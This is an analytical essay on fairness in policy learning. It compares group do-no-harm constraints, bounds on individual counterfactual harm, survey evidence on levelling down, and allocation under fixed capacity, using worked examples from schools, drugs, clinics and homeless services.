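*Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* adapts Viviano and Bradic's approach to American coal-fired power plants. The researchers used 2005 data on 2,213,471 people on Medicare, public health insurance mainly for older people. They ranked postal areas by the share of these people who also qualified for Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and treated the top quarter of areas as the high-poverty group. They estimated that fitting scrubbers to all 459 plants would cost about $48.8 billion.

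About 99 per cent of the scrubbers would lower overall mortality, but high-poverty areas would benefit less than others. A plan that only maximised the reduction in deaths therefore widened the gap between the groups. The fair plan kept the gap small by accepting a smaller benefit for low-poverty areas. It did not prioritise a set of plants in the Southeast and centre of the country, as the most effective plan did.

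Starting with no scrubbers, the algorithm found no fair and efficient plan on a budget of 10 per cent of the full cost, but found one at 12 per cent. Starting from the scrubbers in place in 2005, it found nothing to add until the budget reached 30 per cent. The researchers conclude that fairness requires more money. That does not quite follow, because on any budget at least one affordable plan must be efficient compared with the other affordable plans. The failures may instead reflect another requirement, such as a limit on disparity or a comparison with plans that cost more than the budget.

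A further test shows more clearly what it costs to protect the better-off, low-poverty areas. The researchers required these areas to gain at least as much as they would under the plan that maximised total benefit on a 20 per cent budget. The algorithm then needed a 30 per cent budget to find a fair plan, and the disparity was larger than without the requirement. To match these areas' gain under a 50 per cent budget, it needed a budget of at least 60 per cent. Because the researchers tested budgets in steps of ten percentage points, the protection cost up to about $4.9 billion in each case.

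Like Viviano and Bradic, the researchers describe efficiency as "first do no harm", and they state that their approach never benefits one group while harming another, but their own simulation is a counterexample. The plan that maximises total benefit is efficient, yet it leaves one group worse off than if nobody had installed a scrubber. In the invented data, most scrubbers hurt that group, and the average harm to it is about 40 per cent as large as the other group's average benefit. The average scrubber is therefore worth installing unless the harmed group's outcomes count at least 2.5 times as much as the other group's. Efficiency alone is not enough to decide whether to install it, because installing it and leaving it out may both be efficient.

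### Surveys of public attitudes

A public body that needs weights could ask the public. Health economists have done this for decades, and many respondents give answers that no positive weights can explain.

*Is more health always better?* (Abásolo and Tsuchiya, 2009) reports a 2004 Spanish survey in which interviewers visited 1,211 randomly chosen adults at home and obtained 1,013 usable sets of answers. In one of three versions of the questionnaire, 327 people read about two social classes with life expectancies of 78 and 73 years and chose between two programmes that cost the same. The first added two years for each class, while the second added four years for the lower class and none for the higher. Interviewers then offered those who preferred the second programme smaller and smaller gains for the lower class. Each choice implies a minimum weight for a year gained by the lower class relative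 to a year gained by the higher class.

| Lower class's gain in the second programme, years | People who preferred it to two years for each class | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 261 (80%) | more than 1 |
| 3 | 249 (76%) | more than 2 |
| 2.5 | 233 (71%) | more than 4 |
| 2 | 200 (61%) | no positive weight on the higher class fits |
| 1.5 | 165 (50%) | negative weight on the higher class |

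In the fourth row, the lower class gets two years either way, so 200 people turned down two extra years for the higher class that would have taken nothing from the lower class. In the last row, both classes do worse than under the first programme. That choice fits a weighted sum only if an extra year for the higher class counts as a harm at least as bad as the lower class losing a quarter of a year. A 1999 survey of 973 people had already found that 57 per cent would turn down the two extra years for the higher class.

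Critics of the 1999 survey had suggested that its design produced the result, so the new survey tested several alternative explanations. People who did not care about distribution might have picked the second programme only because they had to choose, but when interviewers offered "equally good" as an answer, under 7 per cent took it. The gradual reduction in the gain might have led people to stick with their first answer, but a further 345 people who saw the same choices in random order answered almost identically. Swapping the programmes' positions on the page reduced initial support for the second programme from 80 to 73 per cent, a difference that Abásolo and Tsuchiya did not find significant.

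They also asked 341 people a more direct question, in which the lower class always gained two years. Forty-nine per cent refused an extra half-year for the higher class that would have taken nothing from anyone, 38 per cent accepted it and 13 per cent were indifferent. When the extra was two and a half years, 63 per cent refused it.

Some respondents may have used health to make up for differences in wealth. When the same 341 people considered rich and poor groups with equal life expectancy, 80 per cent preferred a year for each group to two years for the rich, but only 53 per cent preferred that to two years for the poor.

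Confusion is another possible explanation. Comerford, Tufte-Hewett and Bridger (2023), in *Public preferences to trade-off gains in total health for health equality*, gave 495 people in the United States and Britain a series of choices between health programmes for the richest and poorest fifths of the population. In the last choice, one programme narrowed the gap between the two groups but gave both of them less than the alternative did. It was chosen by 36 per cent of people when the programmes were abstract and 26 per cent when they distributed scarce Covid-19 medicines. People who chose this programme were much more likely to contradict themselves elsewhere in the series.

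These results suggest that part of the support for levelling down comes from people losing track of an abstract task. But they are not decisive, because the Covid-19 group also read a passage about how Utah rationed treatment, which could have changed people's views as well as their understanding. A quarter still levelled down in the concrete version. People who believed that the rich outlived the poor by a wider margin were more likely to do so, which would be surprising if the answers were only mistakes.

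In *Why object to inequalities in health and wellbeing?*, Field, Smith and colleagues (2026) held online discussions with 53 people in Britain and interviewed another 15 by telephone about two groups on an imaginary island. About half always chose equal incomes over unequal ones, even when nobody was better off with equality. They said an equal island would be fairer and more harmonious, and everyone there would still have enough. Participants objected to inequality in healthy years of life more often when differences in money had caused it. The sample was small and not designed to represent the population, so the reasons participants gave matter more than the proportions who gave each answer.

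Those reasons complicate the weights in the table above, which were calculated as if respondents considered only years of life. A participant who thinks that inequality breeds resentment would see the poorer group as losing something when the richer group gains, and so would not see the choice as levelling down.

Other surveys find strong concern for the worst-off that need not involve levelling down. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, asked 115 British adults to divide scarce resources between two groups and estimated that 98.7 per cent would give up some total health to help the worse-off group. People can hold this preference and still give positive weight to both groups.

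Moreover, every programme in the Spanish and Covid-19 studies added years of life. Respondents who "levelled down" withheld a gain from the better-off without taking away anything they had. A do-no-harm constraint measured from current life expectancy would permit every option in both studies. The answers are therefore weak evidence that the public would accept policy Y, which lowers B's pass rate below its present level.

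### Arbitrary weights, consent and compensation

Many decisions do not need exact weights. Weights inferred from surveys vary with the wording of the question, and Viviano and Bradic's vary with the measure of unfairness, so a critic may conclude that any particular number is arbitrary. But Y is rejected and W beats X at all positive weights, so the education authority only has to decide whether a point for A is worth more or less than 4.3 points for B. It can publish that threshold and defend its choice. A ban on losses also sets a rate of exchange, an infinite one, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

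A more serious objection is that B's students have not consented to their loss. In a weighted total, A's eight-point gain under Z can offset B's five-point loss, although no student in B receives any of the gain. Rawls criticised utilitarianism for treating different people's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. Prioritarian weights change how large a gain is needed to offset a loss, but B's students are still made worse off for the benefit of others.

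One reply, associated with the economist John Harsanyi, is to ask what people would choose if they did not know which group they would belong to. Someone with an equal chance of being in either group, who cared only about passing, would prefer Z to the baseline because it offers a 51.5 per cent chance instead of 50. They would also prefer X to Z, and W to both. But B's students do know which group they are in, and they may not agree now, even though they would have agreed without knowing. Losses will not even out over many decisions if the authority always favours the group that is behind, because B will then lose each time until the gap closes.

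Compensating B might answer the complaint about consent, but only if B actually receives the payment. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests under which a change can count as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. Passing such a test therefore does not answer the complaint.

Actual compensation would do more. The winners under Z cannot transfer examination passes to B, but the authority could pay for tutoring that brought B back to 60 per cent. A would then be at 48 per cent and B at 60, which would satisfy the do-no-harm constraint and be better for A than X. But the budget covers Z and may not cover the tutoring as well.

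Compensating the particular people who lose is harder still. Opocher suggests picturing regret, the welfare lost by missing the best policy, as a compensation bill. The policymaker would pay everyone whom the policy assigned wrongly an amount equal to the intervention's effect on them, and the worst-case regret would be the largest bill the policymaker might face. Opocher adds that such a bill may be impossible to pay in practice, because some effects have no monetary value and some mistakes cannot be identified. Under Z, B's pass rate falls from 60 to 55 per cent, but the authority cannot tell which of the students who failed would have passed with their old teachers. It could offer help to everyone in B, though much of that help would go to students whom the move had not harmed.

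## The view that harm must be judged person by person

Policy W, which provides better-trained teachers, satisfies a do-no-harm constraint because both groups' pass rates rise. But a student who would have passed with the old teacher may fail with the new one, because new teachers suit some students better than others. A group's pass rate still rises if more of its students switch from failing to passing than from passing to failing. Some critics of group rules conclude that an agency should limit individual harm, which occurs when a person's outcome is worse under the new policy than it would have been under the baseline.

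A do-no-harm constraint blocks policy Z, under which B's students lose their teachers to A's schools, but it allows the same kind of trade between members of a single group. A student in A who fails because of W does not benefit when a classmate passes.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss an example by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that suggests averages don't capture everything that matters. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. A mild treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic treatment cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments result in 80 per cent of patients recovering, yet doctors systematically favour the mild one. An obvious explanation is that half of those killed by the drastic treatment, a tenth of all patients, would have recovered untreated.

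### How many losers an average can hide

For a yes-or-no outcome such as passing an examination, there are four types of student.

| | Passes under the new policy | Fails under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes at the baseline** | unaffected (share a) | harmed (share h) |
| **Fails at the baseline** | helped (share b) | unaffected (share n) |

The pass rate at the baseline is p₀ = a + h, and the pass rate under the new policy is p₁ = a + b. Subtracting one from the other gives p₁ − p₀ = b − h, so the change in the average is the share helped minus the share harmed. Since b cannot be negative, h is at least p₀ − p₁. The harmed students all pass at the baseline and all fail under the new policy, so h cannot exceed p₀ or 1 − p₁. Therefore

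max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

For group A under W, p₀ is 40 per cent and p₁ is 45 per cent, so between 0 and 40 per cent of the group may be harmed. The table shows the two extremes.

| Share of group A, % | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass either way | 40 | 0 |
| Helped | 5 | 45 |
| Harmed | 0 | 40 |
| Fail either way | 55 | 15 |

The same calculation gives a range of 0 to 32 per cent for group B under W, and 5 to 45 per cent for B under Z. If a group's average falls, the share of its members who lost must be at least as large as the fall, but some members may lose even when the average rises. The upper limits are only arithmetically possible. It is hard to believe that better-trained teachers would fail every student in A who would otherwise have passed.

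A randomised trial would not narrow the range. Suppose the authority assigns half of A's students to the new teachers by lottery and finds pass rates of 45 and 40 per cent, with enough students that sampling error is negligible. Both columns of the table are consistent with this result. No student sits the examination under both policies, so the trial cannot show how many would pass under one and fail under the other. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proves that data of this kind determine the share harmed only in degenerate cases, where everyone with the same recorded characteristics has the same outcome under at least one of the policies.

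The authority can best narrow the range by using what it knows about the students. Assuming that the policy harms nobody would close the range, but it would also assume the answer. Suppose half of group A are confident readers, whose pass rate falls from 70 to 50 per cent under W, and the other half are weak readers, whose rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The group's average pass rate still rises from 40 to 45 per cent. Between 20 and 50 per cent of the confident readers are harmed, and between 0 and 10 per cent of the weak readers. The range for the whole group therefore shrinks from 0–40 per cent to 10–30 per cent.

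Kallus applied this method to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The outcome was finding work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who found work. The lower bound on the share harmed was zero when calculated without personal characteristics, but including them raised both the bound and its confidence limit above zero, so some people would be worse off. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

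The lower bound comes entirely from types of people whose average outcome falls, like the confident readers. Proving that a policy harms individuals therefore requires finding a smaller group that loses on average. An agency can remove all the harm it can prove by leaving such groups on the old programme. The data will then always be consistent with nobody being harmed, but will almost never rule out harm to some people.

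### The dispute over an imaginary drug

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that an agency can learn more by combining a trial with records of what people choose for themselves. In their invented example, a drug for a deadly disease has the same effect on men and women in a trial. Once the drug is on the market, 70 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women choose to take it, but their survival rates differ.

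| % | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survive with the drug | 49 | 49 |
| Trial: survive without it | 21 | 21 |
| Free choice: survive among those who take it | 27 | 70 |
| Free choice: survive among those who avoid it | 70 | 70 |
| Saved by the drug | 28 | 49 |
| Killed by the drug | 0 | 21 |

The last two rows follow from the others. Seventy per cent of men choose the drug, and 70 per cent of those survive, which is 49 per cent of all men. Only 49 per cent of men survive when everyone takes the drug, so every man who avoids it would have died on it. Of the men who avoid it, 70 per cent survive, so the drug would have killed 21 per cent of all men who survive without it. These men account for everyone who survives without the drug in the trial, so all the men who choose it would have died otherwise, and it saves the 49 per cent of all men who choose it and survive.

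For women who avoid the drug, the arithmetic gives the opposite result, that all of them would have survived on it. A quick check confirms that the drug harms some men. If it harmed none, no pattern of choices could produce higher survival than giving it to everyone, but men's survival is 70 per cent under free choice and 49 per cent when everyone takes the drug.

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man must weigh the 21 per cent risk that it will kill him. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). A man about whom the doctor knows nothing else has a 49 per cent chance of surviving with the drug and a 21 per cent chance without it, so he should take it. Suppose the doctor counts each death the drug causes three times as heavily as each death it prevents. Three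 times 21 is more than 49, so the doctor withholds the drug from all men, and their survival rate falls from 49 to 21 per cent.

This is a strong objection to withholding the drug. It also weakens another of Mueller and Pearl's examples, in which 10 per cent of people die with or without a drug that relieves pain. Either the drug has no effect on survival, or it saves 10 per cent and kills another 10 per cent. They think the second possibility would deter patients who do not badly need the relief. But under both possibilities, a patient who knows nothing more has a 10 per cent chance of dying with or without the drug, so it is unclear what they would gain by refusing it.

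Individual harm may still matter for other reasons. A doctor may feel more responsible for a death that a prescription causes than for one it fails to prevent. Harm to a large share of people also means that people differ in ways worth discovering. If doctors could identify the 21 per cent of men whom the drug would kill and withhold it from them, 70 per cent of men would survive.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, point out that the harm in the example falls only on men who would not have chosen the drug. The drug raises their death rate by 70 percentage points and lowers the death rate of the men who would have chosen it by the same amount. A doctor can therefore decide whom to treat by asking patients what they would prefer. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that when an analyst can validly combine a trial with records of free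 choice, the analyst can establish that some individuals are harmed if and only if the same data establish an average loss among those who would choose the treatment or among those who would not.

The result concerns whether harm can be detected, and leaves open how much weight that harm should get. It also depends on people's choices continuing to carry the same information. If men avoid the drug because of some early symptom, their reluctance is a useful warning, but it may stop being one once a published study persuades reluctant men to take the drug.

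Dawid and Senn doubt that trial data can often be validly combined with data on people who choose for themselves, because the two groups differ. Patients in the two halves of one arthritis study differed at the start and had different outcomes on the same drug, even though the protocols were nearly identical. Exact figures like 49 and 21 per cent also require that, for each kind of chooser, one of the options always leads to the same outcome, which is an unusual coincidence.

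### Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

The dispute stems from a disagreement about what harm is. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish counterfactual harm, where a patient does worse than they would have done untreated, from interventionist harm, where a patient receives a treatment with a worse average result for people with the same relevant characteristics. Experiments can measure interventionist harm. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics often uses this definition in practice, since a doctor who chooses either of two treatments with equal average results has met the standard of care even if some patients would have done better on the other.

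They also warn that nobody can check a policy built on counterfactual harm against observed results, and that when the outcome is death, such a policy will in general let more people die. Its defenders can accept this, because giving extra weight to deaths that treatment causes means tolerating some deaths that treatment could have prevented. They should then explain to the public why those deaths count for less.

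Counterfactual harm is even harder to judge when outcomes depend partly on chance. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allow outcomes to be partly random even given complete information about a person. Suppose a student has a 50 per cent chance of passing with either teacher, and the two results are independent. The probability that the student would pass with the old teacher and fail with the new one is then 25 per cent. If we counted this as harm, we would condemn a policy that does not change anyone's chance of passing.

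Watson and Beckers nonetheless defend decisions based on harm against the charge that the bounds are too wide to be useful. An agency doesn't need the exact share harmed, only whether it is below a threshold. If one harm counts as much as k benefits, a policy is worthwhile when b > kh. Because b = h + (p₁ − p₀), this is the same as

h < (p₁ − p₀)/(k − 1)

For the drug, with k = 3, the threshold is 14 per cent. The trial alone establishes only that at most 21 per cent of people are harmed, which leaves the decision open. Dawid and Senn devised an example to show that the share harmed can stay unknown even with records of people's free choices. In that example the share is at most 12 per cent, so the rule still recommends treatment.

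With another invented set of records, the limit is 16 per cent. It falls to 11.5 per cent if we also assume that the drug does not lower the chance of recovery for any type of patient, including types that nobody has recorded. This is weaker than assuming that the drug never harms anyone, but it still comes close to assuming that the drug is safe. For group A under W, the threshold is 2.5 per cent and the upper bound is 40 per cent, so a trial that reported only the two pass rates could not justify W to an authority that gave each harm the weight of three benefits.

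### Policies that limit harm

Several methods build the bounds into the choice of policy. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, let an agency set separate weights for harming someone and for failing to help someone. If the weights are equal, the unknown share of people harmed drops out of the calculation and only the average effect matters. If they differ, the method picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to an alternative, such as treating nobody.

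They tested it on the records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted into the pulmonary artery to help diagnosis. They estimated that the procedure raised the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points on average, assuming the records captured everything relevant to who received it. Some patients may still benefit, so they looked for rules to decide who should have it. Using the catheter on almost everyone might harm up to 30 per cent of patients, and using it on almost nobody might fail to help up to 25 per cent. As they increased the weight on harm from half to twice the weight on benefit, the rules selected fewer patients.

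The choice of alternative also affected the decision. When harm had the greater weight, comparing each rule with an ideal one that knew the probability of harm for every type of patient led to more use of the catheter than comparing each rule with never using the catheter. Sarvet and Stensrud see this as a weakness of the whole approach, because different ways of handling the uncertainty can lead to different decisions even with unlimited data. An agency that maximises the average outcome does not have to choose between these methods.

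Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, limit the total worst-case harm from a change of policy. They prove that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the best approach within this limit is to rank people by the gain from moving them to the best treatment for their group, divided by the worst-case harm. The agency works down the list, moving each person directly to that treatment, until it reaches the limit. In their invented example, three treatments and two groups divide the population into six equal parts. Two parts are already on their best treatment, and the table shows the other four.

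| Group and present treatment | Success now, % | Success on best treatment, % | Gain, points | Worst-case harm, % | Gain ÷ harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, treatment 0 | 15 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| Group 1, treatment 2 | 20 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Group 2, treatment 0 | 55 | 95 | 40 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Group 2, treatment 1 | 65 | 95 | 30 | 5 | 6.0 |

Ranking by gain alone puts both rows of group 1 first, while ranking by gain per unit of harm puts both rows of group 2 first. If the limit is 1.67 per cent of the whole population, the agency can move everyone in group 2 to the best treatment, which raises the overall success rate by 11.7 points. If it started with the people who gain most, it could move only two thirds of the top row, and the rate would rise by 5.6 points.

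The harm limit favours the group that is already ahead. The treatment succeeds 95 per cent of the time in group 2, so it can harm at most 5 per cent of that group. Moving group 2 to the treatment raises its average from about 72 to 95 per cent, while group 1 stays at about 33, so the gap grows from 38 points to 62. A do-no-harm constraint would allow this, as it allows W. Scauda and colleagues also reanalysed a breast cancer trial and found that considering harm may change which combinations of treatment and patient group should have lower priority in further testing.

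To cap the probability of harming a new person, *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* tests the hypothesis that the treatment would harm that person, and recommends treatment only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. Nobody can observe the harm itself, so the test uses outcomes that rule it out. Someone who did well on the treatment was not harmed by it, and someone who did badly without it would not have been harmed by it, because they had no good outcome to lose.

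If the cap is 5 per cent and the agency applies the policy to 1,000 people, it should expect to harm at most 50. With data from a randomised trial, this guarantee holds for samples of any size, even if the model of outcomes is inaccurate, as long as the new people resemble those in the trial. An agency could also meet the cap by treating a random 5 per cent of people, but this would waste most of the benefit. The paper proves that, if the outcome model becomes accurate as data accumulate, the method approaches the highest average outcome possible under the cap. In a practical test, the method assigned conversations with an AI system designed to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories.

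### Reassigning places in homeless services

These methods are mostly for deciding whether to treat a person, but an agency with a fixed supply must also decide who goes without. Amanda Kube, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler studied this problem in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (2019), using homeless-service records from an American metropolitan area. They predicted each household's probability of becoming homeless again under each type of service, then reassigned the existing places to minimize the predicted number of households that would do so. The reassignment reduced that number substantially, but it raised the predicted risk for a significant fraction of households compared with the original allocation.

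One possible remedy is to limit how much any household's risk may rise. Suppose an intensive programme and a basic one each have a single place. Household P is in the intensive programme and has a 30 per cent risk of returning to homelessness, which would rise to 34 per cent in the basic programme. Household Q is in the basic programme and has a 60 per cent risk, which would fall to 35 per cent in the intensive programme. Swapping them lowers the expected number of returns from 0.90 to 0.69. Because the swap raises P's risk by four percentage points, a limit of five points permits it, while a limit of three forbids it and leaves Q's risk at 60 per cent.

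The limit applies to each household but does not limit counterfactual harm, because P's predicted risk is an average over households with the same recorded characteristics. If many such households moved to the basic programme, the share that stayed out of homelessness would fall from 70 to 66 per cent, so the move would harm between 4 and 34 per cent of them. The limit is a do-no-harm constraint with a negative tolerance and very small groups, one for each combination of characteristics. It is usable because it needs only predictions of averages, but these are less reliable for such small groups.

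Kube, Das and Fowler's longer 2023 study, *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, again found that reassignment could reduce returns to homelessness while raising the risk for a significant fraction of households. Better predictions can reveal more swaps like the one between P and Q but do not remove the conflict over who gets the intensive place.

### Individual limits and group limits together

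If an agency knew everyone's outcome under both policies, a ban on individual harm would make a group constraint unnecessary, because a group's average can't fall if nobody in it is worse off. Without that knowledge, a ban on all possible harm would forbid almost every new policy, because the upper bound on h is zero only if nobody succeeds at the baseline or everybody succeeds under the new policy.

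An agency therefore has to tolerate some individual harm, and a limit on the total does not determine who bears it. With a cap of 5 per cent, a policy could harm half the members of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, and the minority's average could fall by as much as 50 points. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. Under one, the victims all come from one identifiable population, such as poor African Americans, and under the other they are picked by chance. Most of us would judge these policies differently. A group constraint is designed to distinguish between them, which a cap on individual harm does not do.

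Using smaller groups brings a group constraint closer to individuals, as when Bynum and colleagues divided New York's racial groups by gender. It can also catch any harm that the data can prove, since such harm always appears as an average loss in some group that the records can define. It can still miss harm among people whose records are identical. An agency can use the upper bound on that harm to choose between plans that do equally well on average for every group. In the drug example, Scauda and colleagues would treat women before men if there were too few doses for everyone, although the average gain is 28 points for both.

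Letting the individual limit alone block adoption is harder to defend. An authority might refuse to adopt W until it could show that fewer than 2.5 per cent of A's students would be worse off under it. The authority might never be able to show this, even with a perfect trial, and A's pass rate would stay at 40 per cent in the meantime.

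## When a loss is necessary and when it is avoidable

A clinic has 60 follow-up appointments a month. Its patients belong to two groups, A and B, and 50 people in each group need an appointment. A gets 20 appointments and B gets 40, so the clinic sees 40 per cent of the people in A who need an appointment and 80 per cent of those in B. If every appointment already goes to somebody who needs it, the clinic cannot see another patient from A without turning away one from B.

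| Appointments | A | B | Coverage, A | Coverage, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, as now | 20 | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| 60, divided equally | 30 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| 60, with 20 left unused | 20 | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 70 | 30 | 40 | 60% | 80% |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 80% | 80% |

With 60 appointments, B must lose ten for coverage to be equal. Raising A's coverage to B's current 80 per cent without taking appointments from B would require 20 more. If the baseline is the present allocation, a do-no-harm constraint with a tolerance of zero would freeze that allocation until the supply grew.

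Dividing the appointments equally and leaving 20 unused both close the gap at B's expense. To find out whether B's loss is necessary, the clinic can hold A's outcome at the level a plan would give it and search for the affordable plan that is best for B. If z* is the plan under examination, the problem is to

maximise μ_B(z), subject to μ_A(z) ≥ μ_A(z*) and the budget.

B's loss under the allocation z* is avoidable if B could have kept at least its baseline without A getting less than it does under z*. If B could have had more than z* gives it, but still less than its baseline, only part of the loss was avoidable. If B could not have had any more, the whole loss is necessary. For example, suppose there are 60 appointments and B's baseline is 40. An equal division gives A and B 30 each, and B can't have more unless A gets less, so B's whole loss of 10 is necessary. If A and B instead get 20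 each and 20 appointments go unused, B could have kept all 40 without taking any from A, so its whole loss of 20 was avoidable.

Whether a loss is necessary depends on the clinic's budget, the options it has thought of and how well it can tell who needs an appointment. A loss that is necessary this month may be avoidable next year if the clinic hires another nurse.

### Fixed capacity and the worst-off group

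In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) prove that an agency with a fixed capacity that does as much as it can for the worst-off group will make the groups equal. They add that when resources are limited, deliberately leaving some unused would be a form of levelling down, which two of them, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, had criticised a year earlier.

Suppose group k makes up a share sₖ of the population and the agency selects a share rₖ of its members. The harm to the group, Hₖ, might be the share of its people in need whom the clinic misses. If the agency can select at most a share r of the whole population, its problem is to

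minimise maxₖ Hₖ(rₖ), subject to Σₖ sₖrₖ ≤ r.

The proof assumes that the harm to each group falls strictly as the agency selects more people from that group. The best plan therefore uses the whole capacity, because the agency could give any leftover places to the worst-off groups and reduce the largest harm. All groups also suffer the same harm under the best plan. If one group suffered less, the agency could reduce the largest harm by moving a little capacity from that group to the worst-off groups. For the clinic, the best plan gives each group 30 appointments.

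The proposition shows what a particular aim requires, but not that an agency should have that aim. An agency with a more modest aim can take less from B. For example, moving four appointments from B to A would raise A's coverage to 48 per cent and lower B's to 72 per cent.

The second step of the proof fails if the better-off group has none of the resource to give up. Suppose 60 per cent of group B's students pass an examination without any tutoring, and group A's pass rate would rise from 40 to 55 per cent if A received all the available tutoring. Giving it all to A is the best plan for the worst-off group, but it leaves a five-point gap. The authority could close that gap only by lowering B's pass rate in some other way, which would not help A.

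The argument also fails if harm does not strictly decrease with each extra place. Once the clinic has seen everyone in A who needs an appointment, for example, further appointments for A do nothing. Spillovers between groups are another problem, because the harm to each group then depends on how many people the agency selects from the other. The proof assumes that harm depends only on how many members of a group the agency selects, but which members it selects may matter just as much.

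For some kinds of harm, it may be impossible to make groups equal by adding places. Goethals and colleagues give the example of precision, the share of selected people who qualify. Selecting everyone in a group makes its precision equal to the share of the group that qualifies, which may still be lower than the other group's precision.

The number of extra places needed to level up depends largely on the size of the group that is behind. If that group makes up a share g of the population and the agency already selects a share r of everyone, equal selection rates require at most gr/(1 − g) extra places, as a share of the population. The agency needs that many only if the group had no places before. If the group is a tenth of the population and the agency selects 20 per cent of everyone, the limit is 2.2 per cent of the population, or 11 per cent more places. If the group is half the population,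 the agency might have to double its capacity.

### What equality costs at different capacities

Dividing the clinic's appointments equally does not change the total, because the clinic still sees 60 people in need. In practice, however, an agency that moves places between groups may have to replace people who are likely to qualify with people who are less likely to. Goethals and colleagues measured this loss on six data sets. At every capacity from 1 to 100 per cent of the population, they compared the precision of a model's ordinary selection with that of a selection of the same size that equalised the groups. The table gives the average fall in precision over all capacities, in percentage points.

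| Data set | Who qualifies | Equal selection rates | Equal recall | Capacity with the highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American census | People with high incomes | 2.5 | 0.9 | Low |
| COMPAS | Defendants who do not reoffend | 2.6 | 1.4 | Low |
| Dutch census | People in prestigious jobs | 2.8 | 0.7 | Medium |
| Law students | Those who pass the bar examination | 0.5 | 0.3 | High |
| Celebrity photographs | People wearing earrings | 6.9 | 0.9 | Low |
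| Skin images | Patients with skin cancer | 0.1 | 0.0 | Low |

Part of the pattern follows from a limit on how many people can be swapped. Equalising the groups at a fixed capacity means removing one person from the selection for each person added. The share of the population removed cannot exceed the share selected, the share not selected or, for simple measures such as accuracy, the size of the smallest group. An agency that can select 3 per cent of people therefore loses at most three points of accuracy, and one that can select everyone loses nothing. This limit does not protect precision at low capacity, because when there are only a few places, a few bad swaps can misallocate a large proportion of them.

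The law students are different because 89 per cent of them pass the bar. A small programme can fill its places from either group with students who are almost certain to pass, so equality causes little loss until capacity is high. Goethals and colleagues found that equality causes almost no loss at very low capacity only when many more people qualify than the agency can select and the model identifies them accurately. Clinics rationing treatment for a rare disease are in the opposite position because few people qualify.

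In tests on altered American census data, the loss of precision was smaller when the groups qualified at more similar rates or when the disadvantaged group was smaller. Adding noise to everyone's data also reduced the loss, because a model that predicts badly has less precision to lose. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's data increased the loss, especially when recall had to be equal across groups.

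These figures are averages over everyone the agency selects, so they do not measure what the better-off group loses. Equal division at the clinic shows no loss by this measure, even though B loses a quarter of its appointments. An agency with a do-no-harm constraint would also need to see the change for each group.

### Losses that scarcity does not explain

A group may also lose because the intervention works better for it than for the group that is behind. Suppose 90 per cent of B's patients attend their appointments but only 60 per cent of A's do, because A's patients live farther away. With 20 appointments for A and 40 for B, the clinic treats 12 people from A and 36 from B. Moving ten appointments from B to A would let it treat six more people from A but nine fewer from B. If the clinic could instead pay for transport that raised A's attendance to 90 per cent, it would also treat six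 more people from A, and B's loss would be avoidable.

If the clinic cannot afford that, it may have to choose between a wider gap and a smaller total. The education authority faces the same choice when it decides whether to adopt policy W, which provides better-trained teachers.

Other losses come from the algorithm's instructions. If the clinic tells an algorithm only to minimise the gap in coverage, then giving each group 30 appointments, 20 or none are equally good answers. Telling it also to choose the plan with the highest coverage among those with the smallest gap prevents this waste without widening the gap. That second instruction would not have been enough in the New York schools study, where avoiding one group's loss meant accepting a slightly wider gap.

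Rules about how an agency makes decisions can be wasteful too. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* considers a college with limited places and stakeholders who all value graduation and diversity but weigh them differently. Under several causal definitions of fairness, a policy that complies will almost always produce fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some other policy with the same number of places, so every such stakeholder would prefer the other policy. But this comparison is based on stakeholders' preferences, not directly on each group's outcomes. A policy that all the stakeholders preferred could still lower one group's graduation rate, so the result does not show that compliance makes every group worse off.

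### Limited information

An algorithm with poor information makes mistakes about both groups. Narrowing the gap between their error rates may then require more mistakes about both, even if no resource is scarce. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2023) shows when this happens.

In their model, every algorithm produces a pair of errors, e_A and e_B, the average losses from wrong decisions in each group. One pair dominates another if none of e_A, e_B and the gap between them is larger and at least one is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. Anyone who prefers smaller errors and a smaller gap will choose a pair on the frontier, however they weigh the two.

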